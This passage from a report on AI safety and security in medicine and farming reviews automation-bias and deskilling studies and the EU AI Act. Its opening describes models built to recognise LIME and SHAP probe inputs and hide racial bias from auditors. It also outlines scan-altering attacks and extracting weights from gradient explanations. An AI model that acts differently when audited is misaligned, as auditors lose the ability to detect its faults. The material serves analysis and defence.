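A dishonest developer can make an explanation hide a model's faults. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP send the model many artificial inputs, which often look different from real records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that recognised these inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real people. The explanations could then point to an irrelevant feature when the real decisions depended on race. The tests used data on crime and credit, not medicine, but an auditor using either method to check a hospital's software could be deceived in the same way.

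An outsider could also attack the explanation a doctor sees. Sánchez notes that small changes to an input can change the explanation. Someone who alters a scan could therefore try to produce a wrong diagnosis and a believable heat map to support it. A doctor who checked the map would then be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Explanations can also reveal the model. In the four-pixel example, the gradient with its signs is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model apart from any constant. For a similar model with 50,176 pixels, an attacker who saw only the scores would need about 50,000 queries to learn the weights. Copying a real network would take many explanations, and a blurred overlay reveals less than exact numbers. Even so, detailed explanations help an attacker who wants to alter scans, so a developer might reasonably give exact gradients to auditors and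 only coarse maps to other users.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Automation bias can affect experienced specialists too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
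|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advice was wrong far more often than that of software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The results therefore show that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing software that found a much smaller effect, with clinicians abandoning a correct initial decision in about 5% of cases after seeing wrong advice. Forming their own view first may have protected them, though the tasks in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison.

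Clinicians may also miss something because the software did not flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they had its help. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that human review is not an independent second check, and that a hospital would underestimate missed cancers if it assumed readers using AI would catch as many of its misses as they do alone.

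The problem is harder with language models, because a doctor can't check a diagnosis as quickly as a marked spot on an image. In one trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore failed to benefit from much of the model's good advice. Life reports a better result from a trial of 70 doctors. Those with AI averaged 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for those without AI.

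Training does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice. In another trial Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model for six written cases. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect. The problem may not be specific to AI. Wrong advice did about as much harm when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed the same advice to an AI.

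These experiments need to be weighed against large trials in which clinicians did better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Automation bias need not cancel the benefits of software that is usually right, but it makes clinicians a weaker safeguard when the software starts to fail.

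### Did Polish doctors lose skill?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported what they believe is the first evidence that using AI may worsen an outcome that matters to patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

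Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. After that, the equipment switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI: 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

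The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. He also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience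 could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could instead have lowered the rate in all the examinations, with the software adding a few points in those that used it.

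The fall also seems to have been in the less dangerous growths. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

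| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

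The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial did not count growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones doctors overlook when they expect software to find them. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase.

Doctors who learn with AI might never develop the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from losing a skill one already has. But in a Polish study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently.

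Some loss of skill may be acceptable if doctors use the time they save for something more valuable. In a letter about the Budzyń study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to software may inspect the bowel more completely or judge growths more carefully. They consider this change unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

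### When the AI is switched off or attacked

Short outages would do little to change the yearly average. According to a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gains that much when the software is on and loses 6 points when it is off. If *u* is the share of examinations done without it, then:

average change = 8.1(1 − *u*) − 6*u*

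The hospital benefits overall unless the software is off for more than 57% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse at working without AI. If the true gain were only 1 point, that limit would fall to about 14%.

Averages matter less to patients who need care during the outage. A hospital can postpone many colonoscopies, but not the treatment of sepsis or a stroke. If a supplier's system fails everywhere at once, neighbouring hospitals will also be without it and may be unable to help. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, a health information executive at Duke Health, who told a conference that "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth was more optimistic. He recalled fears that surgeons trained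 in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong, and said that better technology later made open surgery unnecessary in many of these cases. That argument is weaker for an outage or a cyberattack, because the better technology may itself have failed.

An attack that leaves the software running could be more dangerous than one that shuts it down. If an intruder stopped a breast-screening system from marking certain cancers, readers who trusted it might find only 39% of them, as in the eye-tracking study, rather than the 71% found without the software. Readers would then do better with the suspect software switched off, provided they had kept their skills. Warning staff might not be enough, since radiologists who knew about the fake tumours in CT scans still accepted most of them as real.

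To keep those skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulations, and separate records of performance with and without it. But small audits would be unreliable. If a doctor's true detection rate is 28%, the rate measured in 100 examinations could easily fall anywhere between 19% and 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from each of the two periods it compared. Most hospitals would have to combine the results of many doctors or use simulated examinations in which the number of growths is known. Simulations would also avoid withholding useful software from patients.

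## The EU AI Act and sector rules

In most of the cases so far, practising without AI, testing a model on local patients and keeping a manual fallback are recommended but not required. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main attempt to make safety, security and explainability binding across sectors. It has banned a few practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Most of its safety and security duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

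### What the makers of high-risk systems must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

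Article 13 requires providers to be transparent with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and the provider has to describe any features that help explain it, but need not build a model that can explain every output. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only when the system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which excludes most diagnostic software.

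Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The experiments on clinicians suggest that awareness alone will not prevent this bias.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article therefore separates accidental failures from attacks, much as this report separates safety from security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers often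 study both under the heading of robustness.

Article 15 may not cover all the attacks described earlier. It does not list prompt injection, but it does list "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which are similar. Its general duty to resist attack refers only to "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a dishonest clinic that alters its own patients' scans.

Article 15 also sets no minimum accuracy. Providers must declare how accurate their system is, but Michigan Medicine could not have learned from a declared figure that the sepsis score would do worse on its own patients. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

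### How a system comes to count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and toys.

Under the product route, a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them.

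The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the definition with household gas appliances. Software that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that just schedules the heating is not, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill, and the Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangerment.

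According to the summary of the draft guidelines in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, keeping a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. A prescription service like Utah's could not avoid high-risk status in Europe just because a doctor approves every renewal.

### Four systems under the Act

The table applies these rules to four kinds of system from earlier sections, assuming that a company or ministry used them in the EU.

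| System | High-risk? | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic imaging model | Yes, through medical device law | Articles 9 and 13 to 15, from 2 August 2028 |
| Health chatbot | Depends on its intended purpose | Telling users that it is an AI, since 2 August 2026. High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for emergency triage, or 2 August 2028 for a medical device |
| Autonomous sprayer | Possibly, through machinery law | Equivalent requirements in machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
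| Monsoon forecast | No | Supporting staff's understanding of AI |

A model that looks for tumours on CT scans most clearly meets both conditions, because EU medical device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and those classes require an outside assessment. Its provider will have to consider altered scans and poisoned training data as well as ordinary errors.

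A chatbot's status depends on what its provider intends it to do, as described in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. A chatbot that only gives general health information must tell users they are dealing with an AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). This disclosure would not stop a false regulatory notice from changing the chatbot's advice. If the provider presents the chatbot as a diagnostic tool, it will probably be a medical device, and the high-risk rules will apply.

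Hospitals can also take on a provider's duties without building an AI system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, which could include emergency triage. Under the Omnibus, the original maker must then share the tool's known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified in advance that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignores such a notice could be legally responsible for a model it cannot examine.

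Annex III does not list farming, so farm AI enters the high-risk category mainly through product law. Sprayers come under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), which applies from January 2027. Tractors have a separate law. If a sprayer's cameras detect people and stop the machine, that function is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injury. The Commission's draft guidelines also treat software that chooses where to spray chemicals as a possible safety component, because it could harm people nearby.

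The sprayer must still meet the second condition. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". The system that detects people could fall under this rule, though companies may dispute whether it covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale. Software sold only to save chemicals may fall outside the rule.

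The Act covers damage to crops less clearly than injury to people. Its definition of a safety component includes danger to property. The Omnibus added a clause that makes optimisation software a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but the clause does not mention property. A model that mistakes beans for weeds could therefore ruin a harvest without being classified as high-risk.

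The monsoon forecast is outside both routes because it is not a regulated product and weather advice to farmers is not on the list of sensitive uses. The draft guidelines generally exclude yield forecasting and irrigation optimisation, even when the software is part of a drone or robot. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already there, so covering farm advice would probably require a new law. The number of people who receive a forecast does not make it high-risk, even though a shared error is most damaging when millions of farmers act on it.

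### What the Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. EU legislators attributed the postponement to delays in setting up national authorities and in writing technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. When the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, only three of the standards were open for public comment, and most of the others were still being prepared. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

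Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection and which AI Act duties can be limited as a result. These limits must not reduce overall protection. Device makers can already include AI risks in the product's existing risk management system instead of running a separate one.

The Omnibus moved the duties for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to the regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including the rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, calls the regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until the Commission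 writes the new requirements, it is unclear how closely the protection required for a sprayer against adversarial examples will match that required for an imaging model.

The Omnibus also clarified the exemption for older systems. If a company sells one unit of an imaging model in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys a scanner in 2029 could therefore receive software that nobody has assessed under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were first sold before August 2028.

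A smaller change affects all providers and deployers of AI, in every sector. The Act used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This duty is one of the few that would apply to a ministry sending AI weather forecasts.

### Rules for a single sector

American law relies more on sector regulators. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. They must also list the device's software components, which can help hospitals check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their devices. They must release patches on a regular schedule, or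 as soon as possible for critical flaws. These duties apply whether or not the device uses AI.

FDA guidance on how to comply with the law recommends threat modelling and security testing. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices also covers data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who can comply in other ways.

The FDA also lets manufacturers get changes to a model authorised in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on patients. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour detector on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes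 that a provider describes in its first conformity assessment.

The United States has no equivalent of the FDA to review farm AI before it goes on sale. The closest guidance is a set of principles from CISA and allied agencies for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise operators to keep a person responsible for decisions, plan for the AI to fail and avoid giving outside AI services permanent access to the control network. They also advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions. A farm that followed this advice would keep a way to work manually, which many tractors lacked during the 2024 solar storm.

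| Rule | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties have not begun |
| European Commission guidelines | No |
| EU technical standards | No, but following them creates a presumption of compliance |
| Section 524B on device cybersecurity | Yes |
| FDA guidance | No |
| Predetermined change control plan | Optional, but the manufacturer must keep to an authorised plan |
| CISA principles for operational technology | No |

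### Common rules or sector rules?

EU legislators argue for common rules in the introduction to the Omnibus. They say AI has its own risks, including unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency, and that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it. The attacks described earlier support part of this argument. Researchers used much the same gradient methods to mislead models that read CT scans and models that diagnose cassava disease, so regulators of both could require similar tests.

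A hospital chatbot and a farm adviser may run on the same language model, and neither a health regulator nor a farm regulator would normally oversee its developer. The AI Act covers such developers through separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test their models' resistance to attack and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

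Sector regulators can also overlook risks that are new to them, as Abtahi and Everhart have warned about medical devices. But rules that cover many sectors leave gaps too. For example, the AI Act's main safety and security duties would not apply to a forecast sent to 38 million farmers.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. The postponement supports her point, because it delays the duties without reducing them. Her criticism is less convincing for machinery, where the Omnibus also changed which law contains the requirements.

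The legislators who defended common rules conceded that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could overlap, and they cited the "specific nature" of machinery when they moved it to a sector approach. Harm does depend on context. If a sprayer stops unexpectedly, the farmer loses some time. A surgical robot that stops mid-operation could injure the patient, so a single rule on when AI must shut down would suit one of these machines badly.

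The other main objection is cost. EU legislators found that the Act was more burdensome than they expected, and extended simpler paperwork and lower fines to more small and mid-sized companies. If assessing a product costs €200,000, a company with 10,000 customers spends €20 per customer and a company with 50 spends €4,000. The larger company's product can also harm far more people at once, so assessing it prevents more harm for the same cost. This is an argument for basing some duties on how many people rely on a system, which the AI Act's product route does not do.

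A duty can move into sector law without becoming weaker. A machinery inspector could run the same test against adversarial examples as a medical inspector, but apply a different pass mark. However, if each sector writes its own version of the test, some may omit an attack already known in another sector. EU legislators tried to prevent this by requiring the machinery rules to provide protection consistent with the AI Act.

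### When one requirement undermines another

A security patch can change behaviour that a regulator has already checked. The risk is small if the patch only encrypts the connection between a scanner and the hospital's archive. The manufacturer can run stored scans through the old and new versions and confirm that the answers are identical. But retraining a model to resist altered images changes its answers and often makes it less accurate on ordinary scans.

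The manufacturer then has to show that the retrained model still finds enough cancers. If the model detects about 90% of them, measuring that rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 cancers. A manufacturer with a stored test set of that size could finish the check quickly. One that had to collect new cases would need about 170,000 examinations, at five cancers per 1,000 women screened, and hospitals would keep using the vulnerable version in the meantime. A manufacturer that reuses the same test set for every patch may end up tuning its model to those particular scans.

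The law can add to the delay. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, though FDA guidance generally exempts changes that only improve security. A predetermined plan helps when the manufacturer can anticipate the change, but it cannot describe the fix for an undiscovered attack.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems could discourage manufacturers from fixing security flaws. If retraining counts as a significant change to the design, retraining an exempt imaging model to fix a flaw would subject it to all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Leaving the flaw in place would not, although medical device law would still require the manufacturer to manage the risk. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating which security fixes do not count as significant changes. Releasing fixes quickly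 also carries risks, as the faulty TruDi update showed.

Disclosure creates a similar conflict. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers about known conditions that could lead to harm. A warning that a model misses small tumours on one type of scanner helps a radiologist decide when to look more closely, but an attacker can use it to choose which scans to target. An intruder can use a list of software components to look up known flaws as easily as a hospital can. Exact explanations of a model's outputs can also reveal its weights.

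Keeping everything secret would leave hospitals unable to protect themselves, just as Services Australia could not protect itself before OpenAI's warning. Providers can instead match the detail to the audience. They could publish a model's accuracy for different groups of patients, tell hospitals its known weaknesses, and give regulators the full attack tests. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on connected products, takes this approach to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities of these flaws within 24 hours, and the authorities can delay sharing the details more widely.

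Some safety features give attackers a new target. A sprayer that stops whenever its camera detects a person protects farm workers, but someone could halt it during the spraying season by putting up a realistic cardboard figure. Making the sprayer less likely to stop would put people at risk. A farmer with another way to spray the field can keep the safety stop as it is and lose much less from the interruption.
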